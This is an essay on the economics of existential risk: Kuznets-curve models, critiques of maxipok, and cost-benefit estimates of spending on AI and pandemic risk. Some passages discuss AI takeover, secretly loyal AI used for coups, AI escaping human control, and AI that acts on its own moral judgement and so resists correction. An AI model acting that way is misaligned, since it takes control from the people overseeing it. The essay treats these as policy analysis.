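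In this model, stopping technological progress can be the worst choice. If technology stays forever at a level with a yearly risk of 0.1%, a catastrophe is eventually certain. Even going back to the technology of 1924 would not help for long, because humanity would have to live through the nuclear standoffs of the twentieth century again.

So far this gives no reason to think the risk will fall. Trammell and Aschenbrenner therefore add a planner who can give up some consumption for safety, for example by banning a risky technology or paying for pandemic monitoring. If *A* is the level of technology and the planner allows a share *x* of possible consumption, people consume *Ax*. The yearly risk is proportional to *A*^α*x*^β, where α and β are positive constants, so it rises as technology advances and falls as the planner gives up more consumption. The model requires β to be greater than 1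 and greater than α. Because β is greater than α, the risk would fall if society kept its consumption constant and spent all its new wealth on safety.

In a poor society, people badly need more consumption, so the planner accepts the risk of catastrophe. As people get richer, extra consumption does less for them, and they would lose a better future in a catastrophe. The planner eventually starts to give up consumption to reduce the risk, so the risk rises and then falls. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this an existential risk Kuznets curve, after a similar curve that some economists find for pollution. In their model, humanity can survive indefinitely only if each doubling of consumption adds less to people's wellbeing than the doubling before it.

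Trammell and Aschenbrenner run an illustrative simulation that begins in 1949 and sets today's existential risk at about 0.1% a year. The risk peaks around the middle of this century, and humanity's chance of long-term survival from today is about 65%. Jumping ahead by ten years would raise that chance by about 0.7 percentage points, because humanity would skip ten dangerous years. They chose some of the settings to make the risk curve easy to see, so these figures are not forecasts.

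Thorstad considered an earlier version of the model, by Aschenbrenner, among the best arguments for the time of perils. But he criticised it for treating consumption as the source of risk, when pessimists mainly fear technologies such as AI and engineered pathogens. He also doubted that safety research always makes people safer, since a device that can push an asteroid away from the Earth can also push one towards it. Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe that the new model avoids his criticism, and it does make technology itself a source of risk. But it still assumes that people can buy enough safety if they are willing to pay, and the asteroid example is a reason to doubt that.

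Thorstad also objects that real governments are not ideal planners. Every country would like others to pay for preventing extinction, and politicians rarely think beyond the next election. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that a severe and lasting policy failure could reverse their result. In their example, protective measures improve at a fixed pace however fast technology advances, so if technology speeds up enough, humanity loses its chance of survival and catastrophe becomes certain.

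Trammell and Aschenbrenner model an acceleration of *all* technology, including vaccines and safety tools, which is a serious problem for anyone who wants to use their model to argue for faster AI development. A race to build more capable AI could bring the danger sooner without speeding up the technologies that protect against it. A forum discussion, *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth*, raises a related worry. If today's risk is low and advanced AI would make it very high, people could increase the share of resources they spend on safety before the dangerous stage. *The Economics of p(doom)* adds that if an AI system's values become fixed before anyone recognises the danger from growth, the extra spending on safety may never come.

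AI may also be dangerous mainly when people first develop it, which Trammell and Aschenbrenner call transition risk. If building a superintelligence is like one pull of the trigger in Russian roulette, doing it ten years earlier doesn't change the odds of disaster, though hurrying raises them if it leaves less time for testing. Faster progress can be safer in more cases if a planner responds well, but this is partly because the model assumes that one safety measure can cover several experiments at once. That assumption is reasonable for pandemic monitoring but not for safety equipment that every laboratory needs.

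The December 2025 version of *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner 2025) concludes that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is usually above zero and may be high. Below that rate, faster growth makes people both richer and more likely to survive, but above it they may have to choose between wealth and survival. This is a good reason to doubt that stopping growth is safe when dangerous technologies already exist, but it does not show whether AI developers are already going too fast.

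### What a small chance of safety is worth

Even a small chance that the peril will be short makes reducing risk now much more valuable to a pessimist. Suppose the pessimist gives a 10% probability to the two-century peril described earlier and 90% to a risk of 20% in every century forever. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth is then worth about 16*v*. If the short peril has a probability of 1%, the cut is worth 1.7*v*, and if it has a probability of 0.1%, about 0.26*v*. Even that is more than twice what the cut would be worth if the 20% risk were certain to continue forever.

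These differences can decide what a donor should fund. Greaves and MacAskill suppose that $1 billion of AI safety work would lower extinction risk by one in 100,000. With 8 billion lives per century and no chance of ever reaching safety, that work saves a life for about $2,500, compared with $4,000 for malaria bednets. If their assumption is ten times too optimistic, the cost rises to $25,000 and bednets are clearly better. With a 10% chance that the period of high risk is short, AI safety work costs about $16 per life on their assumption. It would still be better than bednets if that assumption were ten times too optimistic, at $160 per life.

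It is easy to make mistakes when averaging across scenarios with different levels of risk. Suppose the risk is either 20% in every century or 0.01% in every century, with equal probability. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 0.1*v* in both cases, so the average is also 0.1*v*. But an analyst might average the two risks, take a tenth of the result, and multiply it by the average value of surviving. That gives about 50*v*, which is 500 times too high, because it combines the high risk from one scenario with the long future from the other. Thorstad makes a similar criticism of Millett and Snyder-Beattie for estimating the risk and the size of the future separately.

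Uncertainty about *later* risk does raise the value of removing a fixed amount of AI risk. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, another post on the Effective Altruism Forum, cites the economist Yew-Kwang Ng's view that the *Stern Review*'s extinction risk of 0.1% a year is at least ten times too high. At 0.1% a year, humanity would last 1,000 years on average, and at 0.01% it would last 10,000. If the two estimates are equally credible, the average is 5,500 years. That corresponds to a constant risk of about 0.018% a year, which is much closer to the lower estimate. The post also points out that many catastrophes would leave survivors. A nuclear war that destroyed civilisation might be followed by a very long human future, and models that count every existential catastrophe as extinction leave out that possibility.

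In a reply on the forum, Thorstad conceded that even a one-in-a-million chance of a strong version of the time of perils can make reducing existential risk astronomically valuable. This holds only for a very strong version. If each century has the same value and later risk is 0.01% per century, a one-in-a-million chance of a short peril adds almost nothing. If value instead grows quadratically, the safe future is worth about two trillion *v*, and the same small chance makes the policy worth about 32,000*v*. But this requires the ten-thousandth century to be worth 100 million times as much as this one, which probably requires space settlement or vast numbers of digital minds.

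Thorstad replies that he does not expect any single argument to defeat longtermism. He calls his approach "shedding zeroes" because each objection removes some zeros from the estimated value. An estimate that starts with Bostrom's 10⁵² lives would still be very large after losing many zeros. A 10% chance that lasting safety is possible, combined with a 10% chance that humanity survives until then, removes only two. An estimate that starts with 10¹⁴ lives, for a humanity that stays on Earth, has far fewer zeros to lose, and the choice between AI safety and bednets may then depend on how likely the peril is to end soon.

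## Improving the future as well as securing it

Thorstad's models concern how long humanity will last if it survives AI. How good that time will be also matters, but maxipok leaves it out because Bostrom's derivation assumes that a surviving future has about the same value whichever option people choose. William MacAskill and Guive Assadi reject this assumption in *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), a paper from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI. They argue that following maxipok could even make the future worse.

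In the main example, terrorists will soon be able to kill everyone with advanced bioweapons, and the risk of extinction this century is 1%. A strong world government would reduce that risk to zero. But it would also permanently reduce cultural and moral diversity and increase authoritarian control, lowering the value of civilisation at all future times by 5%. If a surviving future without the government is worth 1 and extinction is worth 0, the expected value is 0.99 without the government and 0.95 with it. Someone who follows maxipok still has to choose the government, because it makes survival certain. By expected value, the government would be worth having only if it removed an extinction risk of more than 5%.

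Let *q* again be the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe and *V* the average value of the future if humanity avoids it. If an option changes these to *q*′ and *V*′, the expected value changes by:

(*q*′ − *q*)*V* + *q*′(*V*′ − *V*)

MacAskill and Assadi call the first term existential impact and the second trajectory impact. The world government has an existential impact of 0.01 and a trajectory impact of −0.05, for a total of −0.04. Maxipok counts only existential impact.

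### Are futures either near-best or near-worthless?

Ignoring the second term would be reasonable if nearly all futures were either near-best or near-worthless, and no action could produce one in between. MacAskill and Assadi call this claim Dichotomy. If it is true, the world government cannot take 5% off the value of a good future, so only its effect on survival matters. Bostrom himself wrote that the concept of existential risk is less useful if plausible futures vary continuously in quality.

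Dichotomy might hold because decent civilisations tend to become excellent ones. A civilisation that had achieved 1% of what was possible would eventually achieve, say, 90%. Wealth could drive this change, because people's selfish wants are fairly easy to satisfy. A very rich society with even a weak wish to do good might spend nearly all its extra resources that way.

MacAskill and Assadi doubt this. A dictator who never died might learn what was good and not care, or avoid hearing any argument that could change his mind. Some selfish wants can never be satisfied collectively, as when many people each want to be the richest. Other people might spend their wealth on sincere but mistaken moral goals. A commenter on *Against Maxipok*, a summary of the paper on the Effective Altruism Forum, thinks people would converge if they wanted to do whatever turned out to be right, because they could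 pool their evidence. That seems plausible, but it doesn't apply to people already committed to a particular cause.

Dichotomy might also hold if there is a limit to how good a future can be, and most civilisations that survive get close to it. MacAskill and Assadi imagine a future with a hundred billion happy, free people living in peace, with the Earth's environment restored. They would not trade this future for a 0.1% chance of something even better and a 99.9% chance of painless extinction, which suggests that it is already a good fraction of the way to the best possible future. But the limit has to be far above today's world while still being low enough for most surviving civilisations to approach it. There also seems to be no such limit to how bad a future can be, since a hell with ten times as many victims is plausibly ten times worse. Bad futures could then vary enormously in value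 instead of clustering near zero.

Another defence of Dichotomy is that the best uses of resources may be thousands of times better than nearly all others. If pleasure is what matters, for example, some kind of computer might produce far more of it per unit of energy than any ordinary society. A future full of such computers would then be near-best, and almost every other future would be near-worthless by comparison.

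The evidence for such large differences is mixed. In one survey, more than half of respondents said their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense. But ten years as good as the best moments of your life seem preferable to a gamble with a 0.1% chance of ten years of the best possible experience and a 99.9% chance of ten neutral years. If that preference is right, the best possible experience is less than a thousand times better than the best that people have now. MacAskill and Assadi remain undecided.

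Even if the differences are that large, several groups may divide up the future. If those who pursue the best uses control 30% of the stars and everyone else produces almost nothing of value, the future is worth about 30% of the best possible one. Raising their share to 31% would improve it without preventing any catastrophe. The forum commenter who expects people to converge also argues that the differences between vast numbers of groups would average out, making the total hard to change. This objection to MacAskill and Assadi is weaker if only a few countries or companies divide up the future.

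They also argue that people should be uncertain about all these questions, and that this uncertainty usually counts against maxipok. Suppose someone thinks Dichotomy is 50% likely, and that the world government would reduce the future's value by 5% if Dichotomy is false. The expected loss is 2.5%, which is more than the 1% gain in survival. That person would have to be more than 80% confident in Dichotomy to support the government.

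This calculation assumes that the best futures are equally valuable whether or not Dichotomy is true. If they are far more valuable when it is true, even a small probability of Dichotomy could determine the result. But by the same reasoning, a theory on which the best futures are even more valuable would override Dichotomy, and so on without end. MacAskill and Assadi take this as a reason to distrust the method.

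### Comparing survival with the value of what follows

*Introducing Better Futures* (MacAskill, 2025), the first essay in the *Better Futures* series, compares two ways of improving humanity's prospects. One is to raise *S*, the probability that humanity gets through this century without losing nearly all the future's value. The other is to raise *F*, the value of the future if it does, as a percentage of the value of the best feasible future. The expected value of the future is roughly *S* × *F*.

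MacAskill thinks *S* is probably above 80% and *F* below 10%. If *S* is 80% and *F* is 10%, the future is worth 8% of the best feasible one. Removing all the risk would raise this to 10%, as would increasing *F* to just 12.5%. Raising *F* to 100% would bring it to 80%. The table adds other estimates from the series' supplement, Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025).

| Chance of survival (*S*) | Value given survival (*F*) | Gain from removing all the risk | Gain from making *F* perfect | Ratio |
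|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 50% | 17.5 points | 32.5 points | 1.9 |
| 80% | 10% | 2 points | 72 points | 36 |
| 95% | 5% | 0.25 points | 90.25 points | 361 |
| 99% | 1% | 0.01 points | 98.01 points | 9,801 |

Survival looks even less valuable if badly run worlds are also more prone to catastrophe. Suppose the world is equally likely to be well run, with *F* at 19% and a 2% risk of catastrophe, or badly run, with *F* at 1% and a 38% risk. Across both cases, *F* averages 10%. But if a policy prevents a catastrophe, there is a 95% chance that the world was badly run, so *F* averages only 1.9% in the futures the policy saves.

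These ratios compare complete solutions, which nobody can offer. They also depend heavily on the value of *F*, and nobody can measure that. With *S* at 80% and *F* at 10%, a programme that removed a hundredth of the risk would do as much good as one that raised *F* from 10% to 10.025%. A funder can make a rough guess at whether better safety testing has lowered the risk, but would find it much harder to tell whether a campaign for better values had raised *F* by 0.025 percentage points.

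A single company can fund research on controlling AI, but changing the law on AI rights or space usually means persuading many governments. People who profit from owning AI systems may also resist giving them rights. New fields take years to develop, and superintelligence might arrive first. MacAskill regards this kind of difficulty as the best argument against his position, and claims only that improving the future and securing it have broadly similar priority.

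### When survival might be bad

The comparison assumes *F* is positive. People with suffering-focused views, who think preventing suffering matters more than creating happiness, may doubt this. Suppose a surviving civilisation has a 99% chance of a good future, worth 1, and a 1% chance of a future with as much suffering as the good one has happiness. If suffering and happiness count equally, the bad future is worth −1 and survival is worth 0.99 − 0.01, or 0.98. If suffering counts a hundred times as much, the bad future is worth −100 and survival is worth 0.99 − 1, or −0.01, so extinction, worth 0, would be slightly better.

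Halving the chance of the bad future would raise the value of survival from −0.01 to about 0.5. Someone with this view therefore has much more reason to prevent the worst futures than to make survival more or less likely. They can accept the calculation without supporting extinction as a policy, since killing everyone would break the most serious moral prohibitions.

If goodness has a limit but badness does not, even a tiny chance of a terrible future could make survival bad in expectation. About 10²² star systems are within humanity's reach, and a civilisation could in principle fill them all with suffering. MacAskill and Assadi calculate that if a happy society on Earth is already close to the limit of goodness, the chance of such a future would have to be below about one in 10²² for survival to be good in expectation. They use this as an objection to defending maxipok by appealing to a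 limit on value.

A commenter on *Against Maxipok* thinks futures with vast numbers of miserable lives are very unlikely, because people who would rather die could end their lives. The commenter makes an exception for suffering that someone creates deliberately to threaten altruists. The argument is reasonable for free adults, but farm animals don't have that choice, and digital minds might not either. If AI systems can suffer, it could therefore matter a great deal whether they can have themselves switched off.

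### Would early choices last?

Sceptics expect the effects of most attempts to improve the distant future to fade, as those of past empires and revolutions have tended to do. A reader in the *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, for example, was "pretty skeptical" that people's actions could have effects for millions of years. Sceptics make an exception for preventing extinction, because extinction is permanent.

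If the sceptics are right, the world government looks much better. Suppose that extinction risk from other causes is 0.01% per century, so humanity can expect to last about 10,000 centuries. If the government's rule has a 1% chance of ending in each century, it will last about 100 centuries on average. The 5% loss then affects only a hundredth of the future, so it reduces the future's total value by about 0.05%, far less than the 1% gain in survival. The government is the worse choice only if the harm lasts for more than a fifth of humanity's future.

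Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), also by MacAskill, describes how AI could make a government last that long. Its rulers could write a constitution, train an AI system to enforce it, and give that system control of the army and police. They could store copies of the system in many places so that no single attack would destroy it. As the working copies learned and changed, the original version could check that their goals stayed the same. Human regimes lack such a check because founders die and their successors want different things.

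Settling space could make a division of power permanent even without a world government. The distances between stars might make a star system much easier to defend than to attack, so whichever groups claimed the stars first could keep them indefinitely. MacAskill thinks groups could claim them soon after AI starts to speed up technological progress. Sending small spacecraft to every star system in the galaxy, and to other galaxies, might take only as much energy as the sun puts out in minutes or hours.

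A regime would not need this technology when it took power. A dictator who was secure for ten years could use that time to secure another twenty, and during those twenty develop AI that could enforce his rule. The decisive event might therefore come well before the technology that makes its effects permanent. MacAskill compares history to a roulette wheel, which is unpredictable while it spins but eventually stops. He and Assadi think lock-in this century is at least as likely as extinction.

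Sceptics can reply that even an AI system with fixed goals would keep learning. A commenter on *Against Maxipok* suggests that new evidence would gradually change the meaning of the system's concepts, and that chance variations in its behaviour might let a society escape its control. Comparing the system with an original copy would reveal some of this drift, but the original could also misjudge situations that its designers never imagined, and a regime that lasted a million years would have to survive a great many of these.

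MacAskill has a good answer to people who want to prevent an AI takeover but think that only extinction has lasting effects. An AI system that killed or disempowered humanity would probably build its own civilisation. Anyone who thinks this would make the distant future worse already believes that one early event can permanently change how good the future is.

Human extinction might not leave the future empty. MacAskill thinks it more likely than not that another species would rebuild civilisation if humans died out but most other mammals survived. If no civilisation arose on Earth, he puts the chance that aliens would eventually settle this part of space at around 50%. The chance that it would stay empty forever would then be about 25%. If the replacements would be as good as human civilisation on average, preventing extinction is worth about 75% less than it would be if extinction were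 certain to leave the future empty.

### What changes in AI policy

Someone who accepts MacAskill and Assadi's argument would still want to prevent an AI catastrophe, but would also care about who controls the AI if it works as intended. In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), MacAskill warns that a company or country that built superintelligence first could end up as something like a world government. He is also concerned that developers could make AI systems secretly loyal to one leader, who could then stage a coup without needing human soldiers. Possible safeguards include training AI to refuse such orders, buying military AI from several suppliers, and limiting even senior executives' access to the systems. He would prefer a coalition of countries to develop superintelligence, or a single country with power well distributed inside it. (Whether any such project could be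 legitimate is a separate question.)

Because people may make mistakes about institutions that could last indefinitely, MacAskill proposes reauthorisation clauses, under which a major law or treaty expires after a set period, such as 20 years, unless governments renew it. Thomas Jefferson argued that every constitution naturally expires after 19 years. The international satellite organisation Intelsat similarly began with interim agreements, which helped persuade countries other than the United States to join. Its members started negotiating permanent terms after five years, and these came into force four years later. A reauthorisation clause would make MacAskill and Assadi's world government much less dangerous, as long as the government could not ignore it.

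The status of digital minds may be especially important, because MacAskill expects almost all future beings to be digital. If they can suffer and the law treats them as property, that early mistake could affect most of the beings who ever live. But if each had a vote, they could soon outnumber humans and control every election. Giving them too many rights too early could also make it easier for AI to escape human control. Since nobody knows the right answer, MacAskill suggests starting with temporary rules and a public debate about AI systems' welfare and their economic and political rights.

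MacAskill also wants governments to postpone some decisions, such as who may own resources outside the solar system. New space laws could require international agreement before anyone claims these resources. Slowing AI development would postpone many irreversible decisions at once, though each country would worry that others might continue in secret. He thinks cooperation is possible because few leaders would welcome an economy that doubled every six months, and because rivals would probably detect a country that broke its promise.

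Some of these aims conflict with safety. An AI system with good values of its own might give leaders better advice, and might treat people well even if it took over. But a system that acts on its own moral judgement could be harder to correct, so a developer who wanted only to reduce the risk of takeover would probably prefer one that accepts correction.

### Maxipok as a rule of thumb

Bostrom called maxipok a rule of thumb, and one commenter on *Against Maxipok* argues that a rule of thumb cannot be false, only more or less reliable than the alternatives. The world government example shows that following maxipok is sometimes a mistake, but people have no reason to abandon it until they have a better rule. MacAskill and Assadi propose that longtermists work on "grand challenges", in which decisions could change the expected value of the future by at least 0.1%. Using this rule requires estimating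 such changes, which is harder than asking whether a policy makes catastrophe less likely.

The commenter also defends a weaker form of Dichotomy. Perhaps *most* of the ways humanity could become permanently stuck with a worse future would leave it with less than 10% of the value it could otherwise have had. Those outcomes would be existential catastrophes, so people who follow maxipok would already be trying to prevent them. They include many permanent dictatorships, and much of MacAskill's advice on coups would follow from either rule. The two rules differ more over moderate losses, such as the world government's 5% or a somewhat unfair division of space.

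Maxipok may also be easier for rivals to agree on. Another commenter points out that the United States, China and Russia might all promise not to take actions that would end the world, but would find it much harder to agree on which values or decision procedures to make permanent. Reauthorisation clauses and delays partly avoid this problem, because governments can accept them without agreeing on the final outcome.

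Even these cautious policies could backfire. *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that nobody knows what the world will look like after superintelligence, so people should doubt their ability to predict how their actions will shape it. A space treaty signed now might get in the way of a better one that superintelligence could later help write. But it can be just as hard to predict what reduces existential risk. A reader of the newsletter version, Forethought's *Against Maxipok*, objected that people who follow maxipok still don't know whether to slow AI development or to continue it and try to make AI safe before less careful developers build it.

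## Cost-benefit analysis that counts only people alive today

Governments already use cost-benefit analysis to decide how much to spend on saving lives, without putting a value on the distant future. This method compares a policy's cost with what its benefits are worth to the people who receive them. Several researchers have applied it to existential risk and concluded that governments should spend far more on prevention, even if benefits to future generations are ignored.

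### What governments pay to save a life

Suppose each of 10,000 people would pay $1,000 to lower their own risk of dying this year by one in 10,000. Together they would pay $10 million, and on average one fewer of them would die this year. That $10 million is the value of a statistical life. It describes how people trade money against small risks, not how much money they would accept in exchange for certain death.

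Economists estimate the value of a statistical life by asking people what they would pay to reduce their risk of death, or by observing their behavior, such as how much extra pay they want for dangerous jobs. US agencies rely mainly on wage data and European agencies on surveys. The US Department of Transportation used $11.8 million in 2021, with a range from about $7 million to $16.5 million, according to Shulman and Thornley's *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* At $11.8 million per life, a road safety rule that saves 20 lives a year is worth $236 million a year. Since the Reagan administration, executive orders have required agencies to compare the costs and benefits of major regulations, and courts have struck down rules that took too little account of the results.

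The judge Richard Posner, in *Catastrophe* (2004), and Jason Matheny, in *Reducing the Risk of Human Extinction* (2007), made early use of the value of life to assess existential risk, and argued that people should be willing to pay a great deal to avoid it. Shulman and Thornley object that Matheny counted future generations when calculating a programme's cost per life saved, but then compared the result with a threshold meant for ordinary government spending. They think a government that funded everything this method justifies would spend more than most of its citizens would accept.

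### A programme that passes the test

Shulman and Thornley count only the benefits to Americans, and they define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. They use Ord's estimates for the next hundred years, which are 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for full-scale nuclear war. If the risks are independent, the chance of avoiding all three is 0.90 × 0.97 × 0.95, or 83%. That leaves a 17% chance of catastrophe, or about 1.85% per decade if the risk is spread evenly. At least five-ninths of the world's population would die, so each American's risk of being killed is at least 1.03% per decade. After allowing for people who will die of something else first, they put an American's average risk at about 1% over the next decade, roughly ten times the risk of dying in a car accident.

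The assumption that the risk is spread evenly over the years is questionable, as they acknowledge, because the most dangerous years for AI and pandemics may be more than a decade away. Ord's estimate for AI also includes futures in which most people survive under a permanently bad regime, which would not meet the definition of a global catastrophe.

The programme they assess would run for ten years. About $176 billion would go on pandemic preparedness and about $122 billion on a network that monitors water for new pathogens. AI safety research and governance would cost up to $10 billion, as would reducing nuclear risk. The total is about $320 billion, and they allow $400 billion. They assume that the programme would lower the risk of a global catastrophe over the decade by at least 0.1 percentage points. For this figure they rely on readers' judgement rather than a derivation, asking them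 to imagine many worlds like ours and consider whether the programme would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in every thousand.

A reduction of 0.1 points saves about 181,500 American lives in expectation. At $7 million per life, the lowest official value, that benefit is worth $1.27 trillion. Shulman and Thornley then suppose that the government pays the full cost at the start and gets the benefit only after ten years. Discounted at 7% a year, the benefit falls to $646 billion, still well above the cost. About 80% of it, or $517 billion, goes to Americans who are already alive. They think a reduction of 0.5 points is more realistic. With that reduction, the $11.8 million value per life and a 3% discount rate, the benefits are about 20 times the cost.

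Even on the cautious assumptions, the programme breaks even if it lowers the risk by 0.06 percentage points, about a thirtieth of the total. The evidence for its pandemic measures is very different from the evidence for its AI safety work. Covid-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, so lowering the yearly chance of another such pandemic by 0.2 percentage points is worth $32 billion a year, more than the pandemic measures would cost. Pandemics that bad have happened about once a century, so these measures can pay for themselves by preventing the kind of disaster that has happened before. There is no such record for AI catastrophes. But AI safety is only about 3% of the programme's cost, and on the same cautious assumptions the $10 billion pays for itself if it lowers the chance of a global catastrophe by one in 65,000.

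### Why they leave future generations out

Shulman and Thornley have a political reason for ignoring future generations. A government that followed Bostrom's argument would accept almost any sacrifice to make extinction slightly less likely. It might pay researchers large salaries to stay away from risky technologies, or build underground colonies whose permanent residents train to rebuild civilisation. To pay for this, it would have to raise taxes and cut pensions, medical care and parks. Voters would soon remove such a government. Shulman and Thornley conclude that the longtermist argument justifies far more than a democracy could adopt or ought to impose.

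They also argue that longtermists would lose little by settling for ordinary cost-benefit analysis, because the measures that reduce existential risk most effectively are usually cheap enough to pass it. Once those are in place, extra measures add less because their effects overlap. In their example, an engineered pathogen has a 10% chance of infecting more than 1,000 people, and such an outbreak has a 10% chance of becoming an existential catastrophe, so the total risk is 1%. Safer laboratory research would halve the first probability, and better monitoring would halve the second. Either measure alone would reduce the total risk by half a percentage point, but adding the other would reduce it by only another quarter of a point.

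Ordinary cost-benefit analysis undervalues refuges, where a small group could survive a disaster and start again. Refuges would save few people alive today but might save humanity's future. Shulman and Thornley would let governments count what citizens are willing to pay for moral reasons. If Americans were willing to pay an average of $5 a year, that would justify spending $1.65 billion a year on refuges and similar projects. In Shulman and Thornley's view, longtermists could try to persuade people to pay more, but should commit to not lobbying for anything beyond what citizens will pay. Otherwise people may suspect that longtermists in government would sacrifice the present generation.

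The claim that this compromise would reduce existential risk by "almost as much" is a judgement, since Shulman and Thornley do not estimate the effect of either policy. The claim is plausible for research, where the first billion dollars probably achieves more than the hundredth. It is less plausible if the most effective way to reduce the risk from AI is to slow its development, which could cost trillions of dollars in lost output. A long slowdown might still pass a cost-benefit test, but if it did not, the two policies could lead to very different levels of risk.

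### How much spending would be best?

Shulman and Thornley test one programme, whereas Jones (2025) looks for the best amount to spend on AI risk alone in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* He first calculates roughly that, if a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than US GDP per person (about $85,000). Spread over twenty years, that $100,000 is at least 5% of GDP a year. But this assumes that the money would remove the whole risk, so he builds a model in which it may not.

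In the model, a typical person has an income *y*, spends *x* on reducing the risk and consumes the rest, *c* = *y* − *x*. After a period of some years, AI kills everyone with probability δ(*x*), which falls as spending rises. The person chooses *x* to maximise:

*u*(*c*) + (1 − δ(*x*))β*V*

Here *u*(*c*) is the satisfaction from consuming now, *V* is the value of the life that follows if humanity survives, and β discounts it for the wait. Spending is at its best level when one more dollar would do equal good whether the person spent it on safety or on consumption. If *s* is the share of income that goes on safety, this condition becomes:

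*s*/(1 − *s*) = η × δ × *v*

The first term, η, is the effectiveness of spending, meaning the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. The second is the remaining risk, and *v* is the value of a person's future life as a multiple of their current consumption. Jones uses figures he considers low. He sets η at 0.01 and the risk at 1%. A life valued at $10 million is worth about 180 times the average American's yearly consumption of $56,000, so *v* is 180. The product is 1.8%, which suggests spending nearly 2% of GDP.

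This formula is only a guide, because effectiveness and risk both change as spending rises. For a full solution, Jones assumes that spending can remove at most half of a 1% risk, and that each additional dollar removes the same fraction of the removable risk that is left. Spending one year's GDP would remove half of the removable part, cutting the risk from 1% to 0.75%. If the danger arrives in ten years, he finds that it is best to spend 15.8% of GDP every year until then. The table shows how the result changes when he varies one assumption at a time.

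| Assumption changed | Best spending, as a share of GDP each year | Risk that remains |
|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 15.8% | 0.67% |
| The risk is 0.5% without any spending | 8.3% | 0.39% |
| The risk is 2% without any spending | 23.2% | 1.20% |
| Spending can remove at most a fifth of the risk | 5.9% | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP removes a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2% | 0.93% |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% | 0.78% |
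| One future generation also counts | 29.5% | 0.56% |

Jones also ran 10 million simulations, drawing the risk at random from 0 to 2%, the removable share from 0 to 100%, and several other inputs from similarly wide ranges. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP and was at least 1% in 65% of the simulations, but in 33% of them the best policy was to spend nothing, because the risk was very small or money did little to reduce it. In the baseline case, making either the risk or the effectiveness of spending five times smaller reduces the best level of spending to zero. The superforecasters' estimate of a 0.38% chance of extinction from AI by 2100 implies a risk of about 0.05% per decade. With that risk and Jones's other baseline figures, the best policy is to spend nothing.

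He adds future generations very cautiously, as one group the size of today's population. Each member's life counts for twice the remaining life of a living American, because a newborn has about twice as long to live as a 40-year-old. This raises average optimal spending across the simulations from 8.1% to 18.4% of GDP and cuts the share of cases with no spending from 33% to 15%. If Bostrom's 10¹⁶ future lives replaced that one generation, optimal spending in the baseline model would exceed 95% of GDP. Shulman and Thornley mean this kind of result when they say that the longtermist argument overshoots.

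### Does the recommended spending pay for itself?

Jones's baseline result fails a simple check. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years costs about $134,000 per person and lowers each person's risk of death by a third of a percentage point. At $10 million a life, the standard Jones starts from, that reduction is worth about $33,000, or about a quarter of the cost.

The cause appears to be a mismatch of units in the March 2025 version of the paper. The model measures the value of future life in years of consumption but treats spending as a share of ten years' consumption. The paper's rough calculation at the start spreads the value of life over the years in which people would pay, but the model seems to omit this step. With both sides in the same units, the best level of spending falls to zero in most of the simulations and at the baseline, where it was 15.8%. The rough result of 1.8% becomes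 about 0.2% of GDP a year for ten years.

When only people alive today count, the case for large spending depends much more on how high the risk is. With Jones's other baseline figures, spending is worthwhile only if the risk over the decade exceeds about 2.4%, so a 1% risk would justify none. At a 5% risk, the best amount is about 8% of GDP a year. If one future generation is also counted, the best amount at a 1% risk is about 5% of GDP a year.

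These results also depend on a very pessimistic assumption about how much spending reduces the risk from AI. In Jones's baseline, the first $1 billion removes about 0.001% of that risk. Greaves and MacAskill's figure of 1% is about 900 times as high. The choice between these two figures affects the results more than whether a life is valued at $5 million or $15 million.

A break-even calculation avoids choosing between them. One per cent of US GDP is more than $310 billion a year, or about $900 per American. If a life is valued at $10 million, a year of this spending breaks even if it lowers everyone's risk of death by 0.009 percentage points. If the risk is 1%, the spending has to reduce it by slightly less than a hundredth. This doesn't seem a demanding target for a sum that could pay for extensive testing, security and research. It would be harder to meet if there were too few capable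 researchers to use the money well.

In *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”*, the economist Danial Lashkari questions whether people can buy safety separately, because most proposals for managing extreme AI risks would also affect how AI develops. Longer testing before release, for example, delays whatever good the system would do, so society gives up those benefits as well as the money it spends on safety. In the paper Lashkari discusses, Jones takes AI's contribution to growth as given, and weighs it against extinction risk in a separate paper. Lashkari also observes that investment in AI was only about 1% of US GDP. Jones's baseline would have society spend nearly sixteen times that amount on making AI safe.

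Lashkari's other comparison is with climate change. The United States spends about 0.6 to 1.2% of GDP on it, even though its trends are more predictable and its damage more concrete than those of AI risk. This may mean that Jones's figures are too high, or that the country spends too little on both problems. Lashkari also asks about AI catastrophes that kill nobody, such as mass unemployment or a permanent concentration of power. Multiplying deaths by the value of a life gives no weight to preventing these.

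### Is extinction as bad as the sum of all deaths?

Agencies normally use the value of a statistical life for small risks that affect some people while society carries on. Jones applies it to a 1% risk that everyone dies at once. One difficulty is that someone who would pay $1,000 to avoid a risk of one in 10,000 may be unable to pay $100,000 to avoid a risk of one in 100. Jones's model partly allows for this, because each further dollar of lost consumption hurts more than the one before. Shulman and Thornley largely avoid the problem, since their programme would reduce each American's risk by only about one in 1,800.

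Lashkari also asks whether extinction is simply the death of every individual. People might consider it worse than the sum of the deaths, for the reasons Parfit and Scheffler gave, or less bad, because nobody would be left to grieve. In *Existential AI risk* (2025), a published comment on Jones, the economist Judith Chevalier looks for an answer in US spending on protection from asteroids. A large impact, like an AI catastrophe, could kill everyone.

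She estimates, generously, that the US has spent $3 billion since 2015. She guesses that this has roughly halved the risk of a collision that devastates the country, lowering the chance over ten years by about 1.2 in 100,000. In a population of 340 million, that saves about 4,000 lives in expectation, at roughly $0.75 million each. Jones values a life at ten times that amount, $7.5 million, by the time the danger arrives.

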